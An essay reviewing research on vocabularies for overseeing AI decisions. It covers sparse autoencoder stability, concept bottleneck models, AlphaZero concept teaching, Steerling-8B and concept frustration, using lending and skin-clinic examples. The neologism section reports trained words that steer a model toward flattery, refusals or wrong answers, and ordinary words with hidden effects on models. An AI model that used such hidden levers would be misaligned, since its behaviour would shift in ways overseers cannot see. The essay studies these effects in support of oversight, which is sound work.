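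Hewitt and colleagues also think new words reduce confirmation bias. Researchers like to find human concepts in networks, so they tend to see them too readily. Hewitt and colleagues ask why safety teams at leading companies would not be using a model's concept of safety if researchers had already located it. Suppose the lender labels its payday feature "irregular spending". A loan officer will assume it covers whatever she already thinks of as irregular. If the label is an invented word such as "drennic", she has to ask what it means. The protection may not last, because a colleague will probably tell her it is a kind of irregular spending.

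Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views, one of which is that the gap will close on its own as models improve. They reply that models still react to changes in the input that mean nothing to people, and that machines which outperform humans will probably widen the gap. The second reply is weaker, since a machine could outperform humans by calculating further with familiar concepts. The evidence from chess is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be recovered from the program, although it was trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy in its deeper layers was only 50%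 to 65%. If other systems are similar, human concepts describe the early processing better than the stages closest to the decision.

Another view is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express anything new. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy and that short words combine easily, as "house" does in "houseboat". This is a weaker claim than the title of their paper, which says that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary. A short word would help a loan officer who sees the payday pattern forty times a week, but an applicant who receives one letter needs the description, because "drennic" is unlikely to count as a specific reason for refusing her.

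One of the last two views calls for a complete map of a model's features and circuits, and the other for an exact account of the mechanism with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such a map is feasible for large models. They also note that mapping every nerve connection in a small worm was not enough for biologists to understand the animal. Nobody knows which level of detail an exact account should use, and describing individual atoms would be absurd. An auditor with months to work might still want the map, but a dermatologist could not use it while seeing a patient.

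### Whether there is a stable set to adopt

A designer should check whether a second search would find a feature again before naming it. The usual search tool is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features and starts training from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets those starting numbers. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, maximizing the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its direction and its partner's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

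The overlap was 42% for a smaller language model and autoencoders with about 33,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for that model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others. The overlap increased with more training but was lower for larger autoencoders.

Many of the unshared features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. A designer who had run only the second search would probably not have found the first feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activity but does not list the features that the model truly uses. The "model's own concepts" therefore depend partly on the choices of whoever sets up the search.

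Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, a small, old language model. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a close match. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

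The stable features contributed most to reconstructing GPT-2's activity and preserving its ability to predict the next word. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing features and measuring how much both got worse. Removing unstable features had little effect, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to be more trivial. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring", a fragment of a word, for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones.

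The unstable features rarely came back individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activity in every run, so they were not pure noise. One possible explanation is that each run divides the same space along different directions, as two surveyors might map the same field with one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data whose true features they knew. They had 80 features point in all directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly in every run but divided up the plane differently each time, so a feature found there had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

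As a precaution, a designer can train several autoencoders and consider only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, built new autoencoders from the most reproducible features and trained them briefly. The new autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as ordinary ones. Once the lender has adopted a feature such as "drennic", it should also keep that version of the autoencoder, because a retrained one may not contain the feature.

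Stability doesn't show whether a feature is a good reason for a decision. If a skin classifier relies on rulers, its ruler feature is probably very stable.

### Choosing a few features for one task

Thousands of stable features are still too many for a dermatologist to read. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build a concept bottleneck model from a small selection of them.

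1. A developer trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on top of an existing image network. A sparse autoencoder supplies a pool of 8,192 unnamed features.
2. A simple second classifier, the student, learns the task from only the features selected so far.
3. The system finds the images on which those features account worst for the teacher's output, and the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the student.
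4. From the features active in those parts, it adds the one that best explains the remaining difference. It then repeats the process until the student is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.
5. An automated agent names the selected features.

For a single class, the score in step 4 is |c · R| / |c|, where c lists how active a feature is on each image and R lists the differences still to be explained. Suppose the current features put the melanoma score too low by 1 on two photographs and too high by 1 on two others, so R = (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature that is active only on the first two photographs, c = (1, 1, 0, 0), scores 2/√2, or about 1.4. A feature that is also active on the third scores only 1/√3, or about 0.6, because it would raise the melanoma score on a photograph where it is already too high, so the system adds the first feature.

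On a set of ten everyday classes, the student matched the teacher's accuracy with 34 concepts. It can stop early on easy images. It needed two concepts to become 90% confident that a picture showed a gorilla, and 14 to become 95% confident about a difficult polar bear. Skin lesions were much harder. With seven types of lesion, the student needed about 447 concepts and was 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. That is a long list compared with the 48 concepts SkinCon's dermatologists had for skin disease in general, although the first 135 were enough for 90% of the student's final accuracy.

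The procedure's main limit is that it selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher relies on rulers, the student will do badly on photographs where the ruler matters, so the system will add a ruler feature. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the student reproduces such shortcuts, but expect a short list to make them easier to spot. That seems likely for 34 concepts and less so for 447, and they did not test it with people. Finding "ruler" on the list would help an auditor, but a dermatologist who wants reasons for a diagnosis would have to remove it, and the student would then lose any accuracy it gained from rulers.

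### Finding a name that fits

The auditor will notice the ruler only if its feature has the right name. In Stammer and colleagues' everyday images, the agent named one concept after a petrol-station fuel nozzle. The concept was also active on several pictures that more plausibly showed the handles of chainsaws, one of the ten classes. It responded consistently to gripped mechanical objects, but its name was too specific. One of the skin concepts was named "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", but the images that activated it most strongly were quite varied. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name before anyone uses the system for important decisions.

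A plausible name is weak evidence that a feature means anything. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatically generated names for the resulting features could still score highly. The stability test did expose the problem, because few of these features reappeared when the researchers changed the random seed.

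Many concepts also need more than one word. For example, a language model asked to name the edge of an object whose gravity traps light should represent the concept of a black hole before it answers "event horizon". Methods that translate the model's activity into single words may show only "black", which would fit black coffee just as well. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use these single words as clues from which the model generates whole phrases, then measure how closely each phrase matches the activity. They tested five models on 2,400 sentences that hinted at a concept without naming it. On average, the right phrase ranked in the top ten 37% or 55% of the time, depending on which method supplied the clues. When the researchers themselves added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten at least 80% of the time.

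Most of the difficulty was therefore thinking of the right phrase. If a model concept has no established phrase, such a method will still rank some phrase first, and that phrase may describe only the nearest familiar idea. This is an automated form of the confirmation bias that Hewitt and colleagues warn about.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a concept from examples without having a name for it. The best evidence is the AlphaZero study, whose final version is Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The researchers began with positions in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. For each position the researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse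 ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v in its internal activity such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. Of all the directions that satisfied this, they took one with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

Most of these directions were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. 97.6% of the candidates failed. The second filter removed the 27.1% of remaining concepts that patterns in human games could explain as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both.

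Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
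| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero reached the same square by a detour, first threatening a knight so that the opponent would push a pawn forward. This weakened the opponent's king, and AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen and come out ahead only because of that weakness. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

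Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but by a much narrower margin.

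A bigger weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group. When Schut and colleagues taught the early version of AlphaZero, they also trained a copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the copy learned less. No grandmaster studied random positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players of this level are less prone to it. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so nobody knows whether a second player would have learned the same ones. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is fair, since it makes it likely that some people can learn some machine concepts from a handful of examples.

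Loan officers are in a much worse position than the chess players in the study. The researchers chose world champions because they were the people most likely to grasp the concepts. Chess players can also trust the model's answers, since AlphaZero plays better than any human and its move is very probably right. A loan officer who studies a hundred "drennic" accounts can learn to agree with the model, but those accounts won't show her whether the model was right to refuse them.

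The grandmasters learned the concepts without new words for them, and the researchers struggled to find any. The researchers described one concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the board, but warned that such labels oversimplify. This suggests teaching a concept through examples first and naming it later, when people who have learned it want to discuss it.

### Teaching a new word to a language model

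A designer can also create a new word that a language model understands. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. A language model stores each word or word fragment as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added an embedding for the new word, starting with a copy of a neutral word's embedding. They then trained only the new embedding, using 2,100 examples in which a user asks a question and requests a "[new word] answer". Each example included a response that showed the desired concept and an ordinary one that did not, and the training aimed to make the first kind more likely. Because the rest of the model was frozen, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

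The researchers measured success as the share of the gap that the word closed,

(x − b) / (t − b),

where b is the model's usual score, t the score of the training examples and x the score with the new word. For example, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. A word that reduced the average to 2 sentences would close 40.9/41.7, or 98%, of the gap.

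They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. To check its answer, they replaced the word in the prompt with the answer and measured the effect again, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
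| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The 83% result for descriptions warrants more caution. The descriptions were not entirely Gemma's own, because a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word into a prompt. A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The description of the word for wrong answers recommended random strings of characters, among other things. That advice would produce wrong answers, but it poorly describes what the word had come to mean.

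The starting words may partly explain the low figure for synonyms. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single" and produced "solitary" and "lone". The synonyms seem to reflect each embedding's starting word as well as what it learned.

Most of these concepts already have ordinary names, so they test the method more than the need for new words. One exception was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, which is a concept of the model's own. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers, the examples worked better than the new word. This fits the original argument, since the new word helped most where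 no everyday word was available. But nobody tested whether people could learn to recognise the answers the stronger model would rate as more probable, as a human reviewer would have to.

The study also found that some ordinary words affect a model in ways people would not expect. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to various questions for the unmodified model, and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemma answered one such request, for a tiramisu recipe, by listing three ingredients and adding "Repeat." The same instruction reduced the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had played no part in the training, from 37 sentences to 4.

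Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym because it works like "brief" for the models but not for people. They relied on their own sense of English to judge that it doesn't work this way for people, and some people might well guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out. Both models come from Google, so the shared meaning may reflect similar training rather than something common to all language models.

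Machine-only synonyms, words that a language model treats as equivalent but people don't, are a risk for any vocabulary that people and the model share. A designer who tests a word only on people will learn what they mean by it, but not how it affects the model. Someone who asks for an "unrivaled" answer presumably wants an excellent one, but the word moved Gemma's answers a quarter of the way towards flattery.

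## Combining vocabularies and finding what they leave out

A skin clinic may end up with three vocabularies. The dermatologist uses terms such as "atypical pigment network", the patient describes what she sees in the mirror, and the developer has found useful features in the neural network that nobody had named. The clinic can connect these vocabularies instead of choosing one for everybody, although every way of connecting them loses something.

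### Translating between experts and patients

The simplest connection is a translation table. A clinic might write this one for its letters to patients.

| Expert concept | Phrase in the letter | Can the patient check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | "uneven" | Yes, in a mirror |
| Irregular border | "uneven" | Yes, roughly |
| Atypical pigment network | "uneven" | No, it takes a dermatoscope |
| Evolution | "changing" | Yes, better than anyone |

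In the invented melanoma classifier example, the dermatologist's correction to the network value raised the melanoma probability to 74%. The letter then tells the patient that her mole looked uneven. Everybody knows the word "uneven", but seven different combinations of the first three concepts produce it.

She replies that its edges are perfectly regular. Suppose a second dermatologist agrees and sets "irregular border" to 0. The probability falls to 46%, so the classifier reports a benign mole. Yet a clerk who checked her complaint against the letter would find nothing to correct, because the network still classifies the mole as "uneven". The letter's reason was true, and no evidence about the edges could have refuted it, even though that evidence was enough to reverse the decision.

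The clinic can avoid this by letting two expert terms share a phrase only if the same evidence would count against both. The three concepts then become "the two halves don't match", "the edges are ragged" and "a pattern that shows only under a dermatoscope". The patient can't check the last one herself, but she now knows that she needs a second dermatologist to do it.

Translating patients' words into expert terms is harder than the reverse. "It has changed" could mean that the mole grew, darkened or bled, so the system has to ask a follow-up question. Bleeding has no entry of its own on the ABCDE checklist. The table should keep a row for it with the expert side blank, and the clinic should count how often patients report something that falls in such a row. The clinic should also store the patient's own words, because nobody can check whether "dark, irregular border" is a good translation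 of "a black fly squashed on a mirror" if only the translation is kept.

### One hierarchy for several users

A hierarchy lets people read the same concepts at different levels. For example, a designer might group atypical network, irregular dots and irregular streaks under the heading "unusual structure". The dermatologist sees all three terms, while the patient sees only the heading. An auditor can use whichever level has enough cases to calculate an error rate. SkinCon's five photographs of scabies burrows are too few for a separate one.

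The designer has to decide how to calculate the heading's value from those of the three structures. Suppose the detector gives each structure a probability of 0.3. If the heading applies whenever at least one structure is present, and the three are independent, its probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The patient reads that her mole has an unusual structure, while the dermatologist's screen lists three structures that are each probably absent. Using the highest of the three values would make the two screens consistent, but a mole with several faint signs would then get the same heading value as a mole with one.

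Corrections at the coarse level are also ambiguous. If a reviewer marks "unusual structure" as absent, the system has to set all three structures to 0, including any that the reviewer never considered. It is safer to let people read concepts at any level but correct them only at the finest.

A single hierarchy also favours one way of organising the field. The landscapers and taxonomists in the tree-sorting study grouped the same trees differently because their jobs differed. A system can keep several hierarchies over the same fine-grained concepts, as long as it records which one produced each explanation. The same condition applies when users select their own concepts.

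### A named part and an unnamed remainder

Translation tables and hierarchies can only connect concepts that are already on somebody's list. A designer who suspects the list is incomplete can add an unnamed side channel to the model, but then nobody can put some of the reasons for the model's decisions into words.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to measure how much a model depends on this channel. They run it twice on each case, once normally and once with the side channel cut off from the case, for instance by giving it an average over the training data. Their score is the share of cases in which both runs give the same answer. If 600 of 1,000 lesions get the same diagnosis, the score is 60%. (They put the margin of error for such a result at two percentage points, but the inequality they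 cite gives about four.)

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the named concepts, the digits, were sufficient. Debot and Marra then penalised the models during training whenever the two runs diverged, which raised the scores and made the models respond more to interventions. In a model that judged whether a face was young, the penalty hardly changed accuracy (84.75% with it, 84.94% without) but moved the largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

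Heavy use of the side channel is weak evidence that a concept is missing, because the decision rule may also be too simple. Suppose either of two signs points to melanoma when it appears alone, but not when both appear. A weighted sum of the two signs can't express this, so the model may compute the combination in the side channel even though both signs are on the list. A more flexible rule would fix the problem but be harder to read.

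An average score can also hide poor results for one group. The score could be 95% even if most of the remaining 5% were patients with dark skin, so an auditor should calculate the score for each group.

### Steerling-8B and its 33,000 concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, combines named and unnamed concepts on a much larger scale. The model learned its named concepts from labelled text during training. No existing list of concepts was large enough, so the company built one called Atlas. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company did this. The figures are the developer's own.

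1. The team sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers and code, and cut them into 44 million short passages.
2. A language model tagged each passage for topic, purpose and tone. One passage about Pokémon got "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide", among other tags. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
3. A clustering program sorted the distinct tags into 80,000 groups by similarity of meaning. The team discarded about 17,000 groups whose tags did not belong together well enough.
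4. A language model gave each remaining group a short name and a one-sentence description, and the team merged near-duplicates. With small separate lists for tone, demographic references and alignment, this left 33,732 concepts.
5. The team trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages.

The team also arranged the concepts in a hierarchy using the Library of Congress Classification, a scheme for organising library books. Science has 38% of the concepts and medicine 8%, which reflects the sampled text rather than anyone's view of what matters. Atlas is therefore mostly one language model's description of a large collection of documents, rather than an expert standard or ordinary speech.

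The labels fit new passages fairly loosely. When another language model rated how relevant the labels were to these passages, the average rating was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept they listed words w with a high "lift",

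P(w | concept) / P(w),

which is how much more common the word is in passages with that concept than in general. If "dermatoscope" made up 0.2% of the words in passages about skin examination and 0.001% of all words, its lift would be 200.

In the first phase, nine people saw only these words for a sample of 100 concepts. They named each list they saw and rated how clearly the words formed a single idea. In 303 responses, they judged the words to form a recognisable concept 55% of the time, borderline 27% of the time and incoherent 17% of the time.

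In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the hierarchy | 2.08 |

The Atlas name beat a human name in about 62% of comparisons. This is a good result, especially as the human names were based on the same words that the raters saw. But the study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library, and the human names came from individuals rather than a panel that had discussed them. The raters also judged whether a name fit a list of words, which is easier than deciding whether the concept applies to a particular passage, as a patient or loan applicant would need to do to contest a decision.

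### How much of each output has a name

At each position in a text, Steerling-8B computes a list of numbers, h, and splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the known concepts, u is the corresponding sum for about 100,000 unknown concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the residual left over. The score for each possible word is a linear function of h, so it splits exactly into the same three parts. In the later versions, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

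Madsen and colleagues measure the share of an output that comes through concepts as

(|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |ε|),

where the letters now stand for the three contributions to one word's score. The following numbers are invented.

| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Word's score | Share through concepts | Share through known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 90% | 60% |
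| Output B | 0.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 90% | 10% |

Steerling-8B's average share was 87.6% before the final training on instructions. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports over 84%. Both figures count known and unknown concepts together, so a model whose outputs all looked like B would score as well as one whose outputs all looked like A. Someone who wants reasons in words needs the figure in the table's last column, which can be at most 87.6%.

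People can name some of the unknown concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors and broken characters. Somebody has to check these names, as with the names given to sparse autoencoder features.

The known and unknown parts may also overlap. If an unknown concept duplicates part of a known one, turning down the known concept leaves some of its influence in place. Training penalises overlap, but the team's measure of it rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, and further training reduced it by only 19%.

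The residual seems less of a concern. According to Guide Labs, removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But Madsen and colleagues kept it because a smaller test model without one lost too much capability.

The design may lower performance somewhat. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged about 58%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

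### Finding a missing concept through contradictions

The designer can't tell from a large remainder which unnamed features belong on the list. Some, such as a feature for British spelling in a medical letter, are probably harmless. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for features that disrupt the relations between concepts people already have.

They illustrate this with an inhabitant of a flat world who navigates the Earth using two concepts, distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. She expects that moving closer to one pole always takes her farther from the other. Then a diver goes straight down and gets closer to both. She needs a third concept, depth, to make sense of the other two together again.

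Parisini and colleagues look for such a concept in a model by training three systems on the same internal activity of an existing network. A concept bottleneck model provides a direction for each known concept, and a sparse autoencoder provides directions for unnamed features. An ordinary classifier shows which directions matter for the task.

Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare directions, ignores the task. Parisini and colleagues replace it with a task-aligned similarity. Let p be the classifier's probability for a case and g the gradient of its score, so that g · q is how fast the score rises as the activity moves along direction q. For a known direction q and an unnamed direction d, they average

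p(1 − p) × (g · q) × (g · d)

over cases where p is between 0.2 and 0.8, then scale the result to lie between −1 and 1. The factor p(1 − p) gives most weight to the cases the classifier finds hardest. Two directions are similar if they push the prediction the same way in doubtful cases.

Suppose two doubtful photographs have the same p. A step along "irregular border" raises the score by 2 on the first and by 1 on the second. A step along an unnamed feature raises it by 1 on the first and lowers it by 1 on the second. The similarity is (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) / √(5 × 2), or about 0.32.

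The test for a missing concept uses the signs of three similarities, one between two known concepts and one between each of them and an unnamed feature. If the feature pushes the same way as both concepts, the concepts should also push the same way as each other. The three similarities are "frustrated", a term from physics, if the sign for the known pair differs from the sign of the product of the other two.

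| Similarity | Value |
|---|---|
| "Irregular border" and "atypical network" | −0.2 |
| "Irregular border" and the unnamed feature | 0.7 |
| "Atypical network" and the unnamed feature | 0.5 |

The product of the last two is 0.35, while the known pair has a similarity of −0.2. Because these have opposite signs, the three are frustrated, with a strength of 0.35. If the known pair had a similarity of +0.2, there would be no frustration. The pair's score is the strength of its most frustrating feature, and the whole vocabulary's score is the average over all pairs.

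These three values constrain one another because they are all cosines in the same geometry. With links of 0.7 and 0.5, the known pair's cosine can't be lower than about −0.27. The same constraint keeps every pair's score below 0.5, so a strength of 0.35 is high, even though Parisini and colleagues give the overall score a range of 0 to 1.

### How well the test works

The task-aligned score averaged 0.198 across 50 simulations of a round Earth and 0.126 across 50 of a flat one. The ordinary cosine version showed no significant difference. But the task-aligned score on the flat Earth was still well above zero, even though depth is unrelated to the two distances there. A designer therefore can't treat a positive score alone as proof of a missing concept and needs a baseline.

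Parisini and colleagues also derived how accurate a classifier can be if it sees only the known concepts. When the concepts and the noise follow normal distributions and the task is linear, the best possible accuracy is

½ + (1/π) × arctan √(s / r),

where s is the variation in the outcome that the known concepts can predict and r is the rest. If s is three times r, the limit is 83%. If they are equal, it is 75%. Hidden concepts that correlate with the known ones can raise or lower s, depending on whether the two push the outcome in the same direction.

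They then generated 600 artificial datasets with different relations between the hidden and known concepts.

| Hidden concepts | Ordinary classifier | Concept bottleneck model | Task-aligned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the known ones | 93.5% | 78.3% | 0.016 |
| Related and consistent | 93.6% | 71.8% | 0.028 |
| Related and frustrating | 93.6% | 69.9% | 0.037 |

Frustration reduced the bottleneck model's accuracy without making the task harder for the ordinary classifier. But the effect was modest, since most of the drop from 78.3% also occurred when the hidden concepts were consistent with the known ones.

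The tests on real data involved detecting sarcasm in news headlines and telling gulls from terns. For the headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden one was the intensity of the sentiment. Positive and negative sentiment rarely occur together, but intensity occurs with both. For the birds, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden one was a solid wing pattern. Adding the hidden concept to the vocabulary reduced the average frustration of the original pair from 0.045 to 0.005 for the headlines and from 0.068 to 0.006 for the birds. Accuracy rose from 73% to 81% for the headlines and from 64% to 76% for the birds, but neither gain was statistically significant.

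The reductions in frustration were only just statistically significant, with p = 0.049 in both tasks. That p-value comes from ten rounds of training on overlapping data, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers also chose concepts they already knew to be frustrating. They showed that the frustration score tends to fall when someone names the right concept, but a designer needs to find a concept nobody has thought of.

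Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not be linear, that looking only at the most frustrating feature is one choice among several, and that their measure of the task comes from a very simple classifier. The features also come from a sparse autoencoder, so the most frustrating one might not reappear in another training run.

More seriously for oversight, some missing concepts cause no contradiction. Melanomas tend to have irregular borders and atypical networks. If rulers also tend to appear next to melanomas, all three similarities could be positive, and the test would find nothing wrong even if the classifier relied on the ruler. Designers therefore still need the simpler signals, such as frequent use of "other", patients' phrases with no expert counterpart, and wrong decisions in which every concept value was right.

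### Proposing, approving and retiring terms

Each of these signals can lead to a change in the list, and somebody has to decide which changes to make. The International Classification of Diseases is a useful model because hospitals have had to adapt to its revisions for decades. In the United States, anyone may propose a change to the diagnosis codes. A federal committee discusses the proposals at public meetings and takes written comments, and officials at two health agencies make the final decision. Changes take effect on fixed dates so hospitals can prepare.

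A clinic or lender can do this on a smaller scale. Patients, applicants, reviewers and auditors should be able to propose a term, ideally with a few cases where its absence caused trouble. The developer can report whether a detector can learn the term, but should not be the only one to approve it, because who has the right to decide on a term depends on what kind of term it is.

Some proposals can't wait for the next scheduled change. In 2020 the World Health Organization issued an emergency code for Covid-19, because hospitals needed one at once. Similarly, if a clinic finds that its classifier relies on rulers, it should add "ruler" to the audit list immediately, even if the patients' list stays the same until the next review.

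Retired terms still appear in old records, so their definitions have to remain available and their identifiers should not be reused for new concepts. Some retired terms need no successor. The International Classification of Diseases listed homosexuality as a disorder until its tenth revision, which the World Health Assembly approved in 1990. Replacing the old code with another diagnosis would have repeated the mistake of classifying homosexuality as a disorder.

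### Keeping old decisions comparable

A concept can change while its name stays the same, so the record needs more than a version number for the whole list. For each term, it should contain the definition, the instructions for labellers, the wording shown to each group of users, the version of the detector and the cut-off for a yes. Each decision should link to the versions that produced it and keep the original concept values. Translation tables need versions too, so that people can tell what "uneven" meant in a letter from two years ago.

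To compare totals across versions of a vocabulary, someone has to apply both versions to the same cases. US statisticians did this for the International Classification of Diseases by coding a large set of deaths from 1996 under both the ninth and tenth revisions. The tenth revision attributed about 30% fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia, mainly because its rules more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness. Without the double coding, people could have mistaken the effect of the new rules for medical progress.

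Suppose a clinic revises its definition of "irregular border" and tests both definitions on the same 1,000 lesions. The old definition applies to 400 and the new one to 320, a ratio of 0.8. The following year, the new definition applies to 360 of 1,000 lesions. That corresponds to 450 under the old definition (360 / 0.8), so irregular borders have probably become more common, even though 360 is lower than the original 400. The ratio may not hold if the clinic starts to see different patients, so the clinic should repeat the test from time to time.

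A ratio can correct totals but not individual records. The American version of the tenth revision has separate codes for a broken left wrist and a broken right wrist, but the ninth did not record the side, so converting an old code into a new one requires the patient's notes. If a patient contests an old diagnosis, the clinic should likewise start from the original photograph. It needs the old definition and detector to check whether the decision was correct by the rules of the time, and the new ones to decide whether the patient needs another examination.

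## Testing whether the vocabulary improves oversight

A vocabulary with careful definitions and accurate detectors may still not help anyone catch a wrong decision. To test whether it helps, a designer has to give it to the people who will use it, show them decisions whose correct answers she already knows, and count what they get right and wrong.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a skin clinic is choosing between expert terms, lay terms and concepts taken from the model. It collects lesions with biopsy results and randomly assigns each reviewer to one vocabulary. Every reviewer sees the same lesions and the same model diagnoses, and can accept or overturn each diagnosis.

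The clinic can easily keep the model the same if the vocabularies differ only in wording, as with "irregular border" and "ragged edges". If they contain different concepts, each needs its own concept bottleneck model, and the three models will make different mistakes. The clinic can then test reviewers only on lesions for which all three models give the same diagnosis. It should also report each model's accuracy on the full set, because a vocabulary that is pleasant to use can still make the model less accurate.

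Each reviewer should get only one vocabulary, because people learn from the first one they use. In a study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each with only the AI's diagnosis to help them, then diagnosed the same images again with explanations in dermatologists' terms. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, but part of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. Results also varied widely, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

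The clinic also needs two comparison groups, one that works without the AI and one that sees the AI's diagnosis but no concepts. Otherwise it can't tell whether a good result comes from the vocabulary, the AI's advice or the reviewers' own skill.

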